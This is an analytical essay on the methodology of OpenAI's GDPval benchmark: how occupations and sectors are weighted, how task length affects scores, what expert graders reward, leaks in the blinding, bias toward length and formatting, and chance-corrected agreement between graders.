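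Wang and colleagues, who are outside OpenAI, used GPT-5 to match 43 AI benchmarks to the same 41 activities. They found that GDPval covers 24 of them (58.5%), close to OpenAI's count of 26. No other benchmark covered more, and GDPval also tied for first on job families, with 11 of 23. Most of the benchmarks focused on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, while software developers are only one of GDPval's 44 occupations. Although GDPval covers little of each job, it includes more kinds of work than the other benchmarks in the comparison.

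In all of these percentages, a task that millions of people do every hour counts the same as one that a few thousand do once a year, so none of them measures how much labour the tasks represent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) instead bases its tasks on skills that many occupations share, and measures coverage by the share of employment in jobs that use each skill. GDPval's team could have done something similar, because it had already used O*NET's frequency ratings to calculate the digital scores.

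Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined one public GDPval task, in which a compliance worker builds a risk assessment tool for reviewing applicants for federal grants. They class the task as design. Inspection and record-keeping would come later, when somebody used the tool in a review. A compliance officer might build such a tool once and then use it for years, but the test includes only the building. Hua and colleagues warn that a benchmark can sample a small part of an occupation "while carrying the name of the entire profession". They add that five public tasks per occupation are too few to show that the tasks cover it. They analysed only this task, so they do not show how common the problem is.

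### Weighting by pay or by GDP

The pay figures that Patwardhan and colleagues used for their selection make it possible to calculate how far the equal counting of occupations departs from the labour market:

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total pay of its chosen occupations | Share of all 44 occupations' pay | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2.1% | 11.4% |
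| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Finance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1.2% | 11.4% |

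The real estate and information sectors account for 50 of the 220 tasks but only about 3% of total pay. General and operations managers earn 16% of total pay but account for 2.3% of the tasks. Per dollar of pay, a concierge task influences the score 265 times as much as a general manager's task.

The table also shows that a sector's share of GDP is a poor guide to its labour. Real estate is the largest sector by GDP, yet its chosen occupations earn less than those of any other sector except information. The main reason is that the sector's measured output includes both the rent that tenants pay and imputed rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent the homes they live in. Very little of this is payment for anyone's work. For example, homeowners add to GDP by living in their own homes, even if they employ no estate agent, property manager or concierge.

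GDPval uses GDP shares only to decide which sectors enter, so imputed rent doesn't give real estate extra weight once it is in. It does in a published reweighting of the same tasks. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, object that equal weights reflect the design of the sample and not the size of each sector. They give each sector its share of GDP and divide that among its occupations by employment. Their formula for the weight of an occupation *o* in sector *s* is:

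weight of *o* = (GDP share of *s* among the nine sectors) × (employment in *o* / employment in all chosen occupations of *s*)

This formula, which weights by GDP share, gives 3.9% of the weight to concierges and recreation workers (about 350,000 people) and 6.1% to nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists (about 3.9 million people). Per worker, the first group counts seven times as much as the second.

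How much would other weights change a score? Zeinali and colleagues don't compare weighted and unweighted win rates, but they publish enough to attempt it for one model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They report its win-or-tie rate in 13 categories of occupation, from 96% in personal care and service down to 28% for health care practitioners. Combining those rates with three sets of weights gives these overall scores:

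| How the categories count | GLM 5.2's overall win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| By number of occupations | 57.5% |
| By Zeinali and colleagues' GDP-based weights | 58.0% |
| By total pay | 60.0% |

The three results are surprisingly close. Weighting by pay doubles the influence of managers, where GLM 5.2 did well at 79%, but it also doubles the influence of health care practitioners, where it did badly, so the changes partly cancel out. The score of a model with different strengths might change more. The calculation also does not change the weights within each category, and the verdicts came from an AI judge that agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. This is weak evidence that equal weighting misrepresents the economy more than it distorts the headline score.

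Equal weights also make the score more precise. If occupations counted in proportion to pay, a few large ones would dominate, and the five tasks for general and operations managers would account for 16% of the score. By a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the 220 tasks would be about as informative as 80 equally weighted ones, and the standard error would rise by roughly two thirds. A pay-weighted score would measure something more useful, but much less precisely, unless the team collected more tasks from the largest occupations.

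### Longer tasks, lower scores

The length of the tasks may matter more than the mix of occupations. Because the 2025 models won less often as tasks got longer, a model's headline score depends on how many tasks of each length the test happens to contain. Suppose a model wins or ties 60% of its comparisons on short tasks, 45% on medium ones and 30% on long ones (these rates are invented):

| Mix of tasks | Short | Medium | Long | Headline score |
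|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly short | 50% | 40% | 10% | 51% |
| Balanced | 25% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Mostly long | 10% | 40% | 50% | 39% |

The same model's score varies by 12 points across the rows, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025.

Half of the tasks in GDPval's gold subset take five hours or less and a quarter take under two and a half, while the longest takes 100 hours. A few very long tasks pull up the average, so the often-cited figure of seven hours gives a poor idea of the mix. The paper gives two averages for the gold subset, 404 minutes in its cost analysis and 9.5 hours in its table of task characteristics, and doesn't explain the difference. All of these times are estimates that the task writers made for their own tasks and other professionals checked.

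A 100-hour task and a half-hour task count equally toward the score. Based on the figures in the table of task characteristics, the shorter half of the tasks accounts for at most a fifth of the total working hours but half of the score. Because the models did worse on long tasks, weighting by hours would have lowered the score. Estimating how much working time a model could take over requires the hour-weighted score, which OpenAI hasn't published.

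Tasks in the full set of 1,320 are slightly shorter than those in the gold subset, with a median of four hours instead of five. If performance also declines with length in the full set, models should do a little better there. But length may not cause the decline. Longer tasks may also involve more files or come from harder occupations, and the published breakdown doesn't separate these factors.

### How good are the reasons?

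Patwardhan and colleagues say they covered only nine sectors, with five occupations in each, because of money. This is convincing, since expert writers, reviewers and graders are expensive. They also describe GDPval as a first version, and OpenAI calls the 60% threshold "a starting point". But money doesn't explain the equal weights. The team already had the pay and hours for every task, so it could have published a pay-weighted and an hour-weighted score next to the headline figure at almost no cost.

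OpenAI adds that the threshold focuses the test on occupations where AI could have the greatest effect on productivity. SemiAnalysis went further and chose the fields for GDPx by expected AI revenue. Choosing work for its suitability to AI is sensible when the aim is to track progress, but it limits what we can infer from the score about the rest of the economy, because a model that matches experts in these occupations might not match them in occupations selected at random.

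The team's best evidence that the tasks are typical comes from ratings by professionals in the same occupations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the gold tasks averaged 4.5 for representativeness, and at least half received a 5. The professionals also judged 89% of the tasks to be as clearly specified as real requests at work. These ratings are good evidence that OpenAI's tasks resemble real work in those occupations.

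The ratings are weaker evidence that the tasks represent the occupations. Reviewers had already sent unrepresentative tasks back for revision, so the high ratings partly reflect that screening. Raters also assessed one task at a time. All five nursing tasks could deserve a 5 because nurses do write such documents, even if they spend most of their shifts on other things. The team could test for this by showing a nurse all five tasks together and asking what share of an ordinary month's work they resemble.

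## What do graders reward when they prefer one deliverable to another?

Patwardhan and colleagues asked GDPval's graders which deliverable better fulfilled the request. In the first version of the paper, the team says the graders ranked "two or more" deliverables, so some may have seen several models' attempts next to the expert's. A request like the golf club's has several aims, so each grader has to decide how much complete steps, ease of use and branding matter.

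### What the graders were told

Task writers joined live training calls on grading standards, sample tasks, common errors and the expected quality of deliverables. Contributors could ask OpenAI questions on Slack while they graded. Besides the general screening, graders completed a questionnaire about their occupation. OpenAI occasionally paid bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks, and its staff tracked how long each job took.

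The paper doesn't reproduce the grading standards, so readers can't tell whether graders had to recalculate a spreadsheet or look up a cited source, how they were supposed to weigh a wrong figure against a missing section, or when they should declare a tie. The team doesn't mention giving human graders the rubrics that its automated grader uses. It is also unclear whether graders who hadn't written tasks joined the training calls.

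The graders in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), who all had a master's degree or a PhD, scored essays overall and on five separate dimensions. Their instructions encouraged them to check factual claims against outside sources. The instructions for an AI grader in *DUET* (2026) put six qualities in a fixed order, with factual accuracy first and presentation last. The grader must give a low score to any polished answer whose central figure is wrong.

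Without such an order, two graders can see exactly the same merits and faults and still disagree. One can write an overall judgement as a weighted sum of the gaps between the two deliverables, where a positive gap favours the model:

verdict = *w*₁ × accuracy gap + *w*₂ × completeness gap + *w*₃ × appearance gap

Suppose the model's booking procedure has two steps in the wrong order (an accuracy gap of −2), covers cancellations, which the human forgot (+1), and looks much better (+2). The weights below are invented:

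| Grader | Accuracy | Completeness | Appearance | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.7 | Human |
| Second | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 | Model, narrowly |
| Third | 20% | 30% | 50% | +0.9 | Model |

One argument for letting graders set the weights is that a pharmacist's dosage table and a film editor's trailer need different ones, and people in those jobs know the right weights better than OpenAI does. The drawback is that the win rate averages over weights that nobody has recorded, so a reader can't tell how much of a model's win rate comes from correct work.

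### The reasons graders gave

The graders' written explanations give some idea of what decided the comparisons. After reading through them, Patwardhan and colleagues found three broad kinds of complaint, about instructions, facts and formatting. They then had an AI model sort all the explanations into these categories and into narrower types. The table gives each type as a percentage of all samples, with totals calculated from the paper's figures:

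| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (high effort) | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Unusable files | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
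| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| All listed types | 14.8% | 32.9% | 18.1% | 34.8% |

Graders complained about missing material far more often than about wrong facts. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files, which a grader notices at once. Some of these failures had little to do with professional skill. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 2% of its comparisons on tasks for audio and video technicians. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude could not take audio or video files as input.

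The listed failures account for only a minority of the losses. Every percentage in the paper's table matches a whole number out of 1,980, the number of comparisons per model, so "samples" seems to mean comparisons. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, but the listed failures cover only 18.1% of comparisons, so they account for at most 30% of its losses and, by the same calculation, 28% of Claude's. Patwardhan and colleagues say in the first version of the paper that they left the label blank when the grader's reason was unclear. Many of the other losses may have involved no definite error, just a human version that was more helpful or better judged.

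The team's summary of these reasons also changed between versions. The team first wrote that GPT-5 excelled on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting, and Gizmodo repeated the point about accuracy. In the ICLR version, the team wrote that GPT-5 excelled at following instructions and dropped the sentence about formatting. The table supports neither summary very well. GPT-5 lost about 10% of its comparisons because of failures to follow instructions and about 6% because of formatting, and Claude had slightly fewer instruction failures. GPT-5's lead over Claude on factual errors was nine comparisons out of 1,980.

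The paper describes factual errors as "relatively rare across all models", which is more than the data can show. An error enters the table only if a grader notices it and then gives it as the reason for the verdict:

recorded rate = true rate × share noticed × share given as the reason

Suppose that 12% of deliverables contain a wrong figure, that graders notice a third of these, and that they cite half of those they notice. The table would then show 2%, close to the actual entries. Nobody knows the real shares, but graders probably miss some factual errors. A missing slide is obvious, while a wrong growth rate in a forecast may look plausible until someone recalculates it. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a given task, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do it. They had time to read carefully and do some checking, but not to redo the work.

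Labels in the first version were also mutually exclusive. If the team kept that rule, a deliverable with both a missing section and a false figure is counted under only one of those problems.

### Better slides or better work?

The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points dealt mainly with formatting, because many of the model's failures were obvious layout errors. The team wrote that "every formatting error is a MAJOR ISSUE". The prompt banned a type of hyphen that some computers display badly, recommended widely available fonts and specified charts at least half a page wide. Before submitting, GPT-5 had to turn each page or slide into an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It then had to check the deliverable against the request's instructions and make sure that every file opened.

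GPT-5 followed the advice, checking its own output in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

Checking a deliverable before submitting it arguably makes for better professional work. A black square can hide a word, and a client can't use a chart that runs off the slide. Offices expect people to look through a document before they send it, and an employee who started doing so would deserve a better appraisal. Comparing the deliverable with the request can also improve more than its appearance, because it can reveal a missing section.

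But almost nothing in the prompt concerns substance. None of the mandatory checks requires GPT-5 to recalculate a total, compare a figure with the reference files or reconsider a recommendation. Some of the advice, such as leaving out links that the graders' viewing software didn't support, suits the test more than the job. The team counted formatting errors before and after but reported no count of factual errors, so the experiment provides no evidence that GPT-5's legal reasoning or sales forecasts improved.

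The 5-point gain is also hard to credit to formatting alone, because the experiment included better software and a choice among four attempts. That choice could have improved the content. On balance, the experiment shows that a model can win noticeably more comparisons by producing cleaner files. This helps anyone who needs finished documents, but it doesn't show that the model has gained expertise.

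The experiment also shows that graders' stated reasons are incomplete. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs had black squares and 86% of its PowerPoint files had severe errors, yet graders cited broken formatting in about 5% of comparisons. Many deliverables were in other formats, which explains part of the difference, but graders must often have seen a fault and either decided on other grounds or not mentioned it. They could leave out factual errors too, so a low count of those errors in their explanations is weak evidence that the deliverables were accurate.

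### How the blinding leaked

Graders had several clues to which deliverables came from a model. Grok occasionally used its own name, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Claude often wrote in the first person. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs were probably another clue, since a grader who had opened a few of those files might have recognised the next one immediately. If so, the formatting prompt also made GPT-5 harder to identify by removing the squares, which could account for some of the 5 points.

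Graders' attitudes toward AI could shift the scores in either direction. A professional who resents AI might mark down anything that looks machine-made, while an enthusiast might overlook its faults. OpenAI employed the graders as contractors, but their pay didn't depend on which model won.

Beliefs about who wrote a text can affect how people judge it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and language models assess the logic of comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both, and found that the labels biased the people more than the models. The people's confidence hardly changed. For comments without a fallacy, their average confidence stayed between 3.78 and 3.95 across all five conditions. GDPval's graders saw clues to authorship instead of labels, which should have a weaker effect, but a grader swayed by them might not have felt or sounded unsure.

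OpenAI could test whether recognizing the model's work affects graders' verdicts with little extra work, by asking them after each verdict to guess which deliverable was the model's. If the model's win rate were the same for right and wrong guesses, recognition would matter little. The paper reports no such check.

### When the weaker document is longer

The clearest evidence that style can sway experts comes from law. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience for *JudgmentBench*. The 30 tasks, which included drafting a client email and outlining a reply brief, came from a private set of legal work compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 produced "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions for each task from prompts that asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement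 and nuance.

Across 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers may have been rewarding length.

To find out, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths in pairs they had already judged. It kept the excellent version and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to a new target length:

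target length = 2 × length of the excellent version − original length of the weaker version

If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker document would have about 2,000. The gap stays at 500 words but now favours the other side. The lawyers' preferences changed as follows:

| Weaker version | Judgements | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
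|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model, in which *Q* is the advantage of the excellent version apart from length and *L* is the advantage of being longer. The excellent version then wins 50% + *Q* + *L* of comparisons before the reversal and 50% + *Q* − *L* after it. Solving for both gives:

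*L* = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

*Q* = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excellent version's original 20.3-point advantage. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

Yang and colleagues do not claim that the lawyers were fooled. A longer memo may cover more exceptions and counter-arguments, which lawyers have good reason to value. Rewriting the weaker version to twice its length, as in the example, might have made it better as well as longer. Oddly, the size of the gap made no clear difference in the original comparisons. The lawyers chose the better version 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. This would fit a rule of thumb, "the longer one is more thorough", applied whenever one document is visibly longer.

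The lawyers also worked fast, taking a median of under two minutes per comparison. GDPval's graders took more than thirty times as long and had to justify their choices in writing, which probably encouraged closer reading. But nobody has repeated the length reversal under GDPval's conditions, so we can only assume that GDPval resists the effect.

Scoring against a rubric did worse than the overall verdict at recovering the intended order. When the lawyers used rubrics written by legal experts, the better version came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting half. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the rubrics often missed the differences. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubrics might have been less sensitive to length, but they would have to be better than these to replace the overall verdict.

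### What clinicians' preferences follow

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, took a different approach and compared experts' preferences with the same experts' ratings of accuracy and safety. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers to clinical questions from 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. For 5,168 comparisons, the team could check whether the clinician's preferred answer was also the one that this clinician had rated higher. The shares below come from its figures:

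| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Clinicians hardly ever chose an answer they considered less accurate or more harmful. In a large minority of cases, they saw no difference in accuracy or harm and must have chosen on some other basis, which is reasonable when both answers are equally safe. But a reader who sees only the vote can't tell these cases from the ones in which clinicians chose based on safety.

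The team then tested how well different features predicted the vote, using a pseudo-*R*² that is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 when they predict almost every vote. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the team calls the "surface signal", reached 0.588, and all features together reached 0.731. Accurate answers also tend to be clear and complete, so the two groups overlap heavily and the small difference between their scores means little. Completeness is also more than a surface feature, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous, and GDPval's graders treated missing content as a failure to do the task.

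These votes look better than the paper's title suggests, but part of the agreement between votes and ratings may be a halo effect. A clinician who likes an answer overall may rate it generously on every criterion, including accuracy, and a wrong dose that the clinician misses affects neither the rating nor the vote. Elhassan and colleagues also found that preferred answers tended to be longer, yet clinicians rated 49.6% of the longer answers as clearly inaccurate, compared with 24.1% of the shorter ones. Models faced different cases, some much harder, so length may not explain the difference.

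### Do experts resist style better than lay people?

Experts seem less easily misled by a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) prompted models to answer more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers and a group of "experts" (the paper's quotation marks) mark the errors. The crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers than the experts did. They also recorded more factual errors in the unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the experts recorded fewer. The models are old, but the comparison is valuable because both groups judged the same kinds of answer.

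A grader learns almost nothing about which of two model-written memos is more likely to be right from how confident each one sounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's text was and how certain the model was internally.

There is less sign that expertise helps with length and formatting. Their effects on public preferences are often modest. In the French government's public arena, where anyone can vote between two chatbot answers, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, or 11.0% after adjusting for length and language. Those increases would turn an even contest into roughly 55 to 45 and 53 to 47, respectively. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the bias towards longer answers in human preference data as consistent but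 modest.

The lawyers' swing of 26.7 points is much larger, but the designs are too different to conclude that lawyers are more susceptible. Yang and colleagues deliberately reversed the lengths, while the other two studies looked for patterns in existing votes. Public voters may also be less careful. In *compar:IA* (2026), the arena's own team warns that some users may not read both answers before voting. The lawyers' results do show that professional experience doesn't make a grader immune to the effect of length.

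Differences between individual graders may matter as much as their training. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined ratings of AI output written in emojis, a task very unlike office work. One annotator gave an extra 0.329 points for each additional emoji and another gave 0.085, while a third showed no significant preference for more. Dropping a single annotator changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases. GDPval has three graders per deliverable, so one grader with strong tastes can considerably affect a task's result. These individual tastes should partly cancel out over 220 tasks, but a taste that most graders share, such as a liking for thorough-looking reports, would not cancel out even with more graders.

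### Correcting for style

Public chatbot rankings already adjust for some of this. Arena.ai, the best-known of them, has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, and *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same method. Each model has a rating *r*. Each answer has a set of style measurements *z*, namely its length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The ratings and the style effects *γ* are then estimated together from the votes:

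log-odds that A beats B = (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) + *γ* × (*z*ₐ − *z*ᵦ)

The difference in ratings then predicts which answer would win if both had the same style. Setting *γ* to zero gives the ordinary rating, so publishing both ratings shows readers how much style contributes.

OpenAI could do something similar for GDPval by measuring the number of pages, charts or slides. Neither version of the GDPval paper reports such an adjustment. It would be less straightforward than for chat, because a chart may be decoration in one deliverable and the main content of another. Controlling for style can also remove real differences in quality. In *What Wins a Vote?*, controlling for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with every capability benchmark the study could use, although the differences were too small to be decisive. The reason may be that stronger models also format their answers better.

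An experiment would separate the two more cleanly. OpenAI could show one group of graders a model's deliverable in its original layout and another group the same words and figures in a professionally designed layout. The difference in win rate would measure the effect of appearance alone. OpenAI could also plant a known error in some deliverables, such as a wrong total in a budget, and count how many graders catch it. The recorded rate of factual errors, 2 to 3% of comparisons, would be far more informative if readers knew whether graders catch 90% of planted errors or 30%.

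## How far do experts agree, and what does their disagreement do to the score?

Two GDPval graders who judge the same pair of deliverables agree about 71% of the time. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, counts this among the test's grading problems, according to Under30CEO. Whether it is a problem depends on how often graders would agree by chance and whether there was a correct verdict.

### How OpenAI calculates the 71%

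Patwardhan and colleagues calculate agreement from the coded verdicts (1 for the model, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for the human). For two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same sample:

agreement = average of 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other states a preference, and 0 if their preferences are opposite. With three graders, the team averages the scores of the three pairs for each sample, then averages over all of a model's samples. The average agreement was 70.8%.

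In the invented verdicts on the golf club's booking procedure, the model's first attempt received 1, 1 and 0.5, so the three pairs of graders score 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for agreement, an average of 67%. The second attempt (1, 0.5 and 0) scores 33% and the third (0.5, 0 and 0) scores 67%. Overall agreement is 56%, which is also what graders would average if they chose between a win, a tie and a loss at random, with equal odds.

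### What luck alone would give

Imagine two graders who never open the files. They hand out wins, ties and losses at random, but in the same proportions as the real graders, *w*, *t* and *l*. They reach opposite verdicts with probability 2*wl*, and each such case costs a full point. With probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), one declares a tie and the other picks a side, which costs half a point. Therefore:

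chance agreement = 1 − 2*wl* − *t*(1 − *t*)

For a model that wins 38% of its comparisons, ties 10% and loses 52%, chance agreement is 1 − 0.395 − 0.09, or about 51%. The usual correction puts the observed figure on a scale from 0 (luck) to 1 (perfect agreement):

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and 51% agreement would be expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore 0.40, or two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

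The table applies the formula to two illustrative models and two real ones, using the shares OpenAI published in December 2025. The last column shows the raw agreement that would correspond to 0.40 for each model.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Chance agreement | Raw agreement needed for 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, fairly strong | 38% | 10% | 52% | 51% | 71% |
| Illustrative, weak | 8% | 5% | 87% | 81% | 89% |
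| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 54% | 73% |

The weak model resembles GPT-4o, which won or tied 12.5% of its comparisons. Graders could agree on 81% of such a model's comparisons without reading anything, because the human nearly always wins. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They explain that these models' outputs are easier to tell from the human's and less likely to be preferred. According to the formula, rare wins alone would produce much of this pattern.

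Graders also find it easier to compare work that differs in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators judged long research answers from six AI systems, several of which were similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only one strong, one middling and one weak system.

The 0.40 may be too high, because the 70.8% is an average over several models, some of them weak. The paper gives rates in its text or tables for five of the 2025 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1. If the average covered those five equally and every verdict counted as a win or a loss, chance agreement would be about 59% and the corrected figure only 0.29. The published numbers can't narrow the estimate much beyond a range of 0.3 to 0.4.

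### Why the paper reports no kappa

Researchers normally publish a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more, and Krippendorff's alpha for any number. Patwardhan and colleagues call all three "less directly applicable" because GDPval's verdicts are ordinal, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss.

That objection is fair for the basic kappas, which penalize a tie against a win as heavily as a loss against a win. Weighted kappas, which statisticians developed long ago, solve this by giving partial credit for near misses. With three evenly spaced verdicts, linear weights give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference, as GDPval's formula does. The 0.40 above is in effect a linearly weighted kappa, and OpenAI could have calculated it from data it already had.

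Other AI evaluations use such measures. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), in which experts assessed packaged instructions for medical research agents, reports a linearly weighted kappa for the experts' ordered verdicts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues chose Krippendorff's alpha for the five-point ratings in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) because it suits ordinal data.

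A better reason for caution is that kappa can drop sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in reviews of scientific papers were correct:

| Who wrote the review | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

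Gwet's AC1 is another chance-corrected measure, less affected when most verdicts are the same. By AC1, the scientists agreed almost perfectly on the human reviews, but by kappa they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Working back from the figures, they must have judged roughly nine in ten human-written points correct. When one scientist called a point incorrect, the other did so only about a fifth of the time, compared with about half the time for the AI-written reviews. The low kappa is therefore informative, because it reflects that the scientists agreed that most points were correct but not on which ones were incorrect.

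Kappa is a reliable measure of agreement for GDPval's stronger models because their wins and losses are balanced enough. GPT-4o's are less balanced, so kappa alone could mislead as badly as a raw percentage. Publishing both, along with each model's shares of wins, ties and losses, would help readers interpret them.

### Is 71% low for this kind of work?

The closest comparison suggests that this level of agreement is ordinary. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare AI-written research reports. At least three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to pick a winner. They agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. This was a hard test of agreement because the team had first removed reports with evident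 factual errors and kept only the two best for each question.

Experts tend to agree more when they answer a narrower question. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* tests models on finance and law by checking their answers against separate criteria, and two experts agreed on 79.6% of these checks. We can't tell how much of that agreement is due to chance without knowing how often answers met the criteria. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts applied written editorial standards they had not helped develop. On about 150 sources, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source and 0.69 for a second, more debatable standard.

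| Evaluation | What the experts decided | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better, ties allowed | 70.8% | About 0.3 to 0.4 (calculated) |
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better, no ties | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Scale AI | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 79.6% | Not given |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Which of several ordered verdicts a skill deserves | 37.3% | 0.27 |
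| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a correct point by an AI reviewer is significant | 59.3% | 0.22 |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | What type of source something is | Not given | 0.83 |

These measures differ in their details, so small differences between rows mean nothing. But the experts agreed most when a written rule largely settled the question, and least when they had to judge how important something was. A GDPval verdict requires a grader both to apply written rules and to judge importance.

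Agreement also varies by subject. Lv and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts. If GDPval's graders differ in the same way, their verdicts on a lawyer's brief are more dependable than their verdicts on a film editor's trailer. Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement by model but not by occupation, so readers can't check whether GDPval's graders follow this pattern.

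### If one verdict is right and graders sometimes miss it

Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that nobody declares a tie, and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

At 71% agreement, *e* is about 18%. Now let *q* be the share of comparisons in which the model's work is truly better. The model wins most of those, and it also wins some that it should have lost:

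observed win rate = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

Solving for *q* turns an observed rate of 39% into a true rate of about 33%, and an observed 71% into about 82%. Errors pull every score towards 50%, because whichever side is better has more wins to lose by mistake. The same result in a shorter form is:

observed distance from 50% = true distance × √(2 × agreement − 1)

At 71% agreement, errors shrink any lead or deficit to about 65% of its true size. Grading more tasks makes the observed win rate more precise but doesn't correct this shrinkage.

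GPT-5.2 Thinking's 70.9% is not a good candidate for this correction, because 21% of its comparisons were ties. OpenAI's "no ties" figures fit the model better:

| Model | "No ties" rate | Rate after correcting for errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.6% | 77% |

On this reading, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking was 37 points instead of 24, because GPT-5 was further behind the experts than its score suggests and GPT-5.2 Thinking was further ahead of them.

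OpenAI could reduce the distortion by taking the majority of the three verdicts it already collects on each sample, instead of averaging them. Averaging leaves the 18% error rate in the score. Majority voting would cut it to about 8%, since at least two of the three graders would have to be wrong. A model whose work was truly better 82% of the time would then score 77% instead of 71%.

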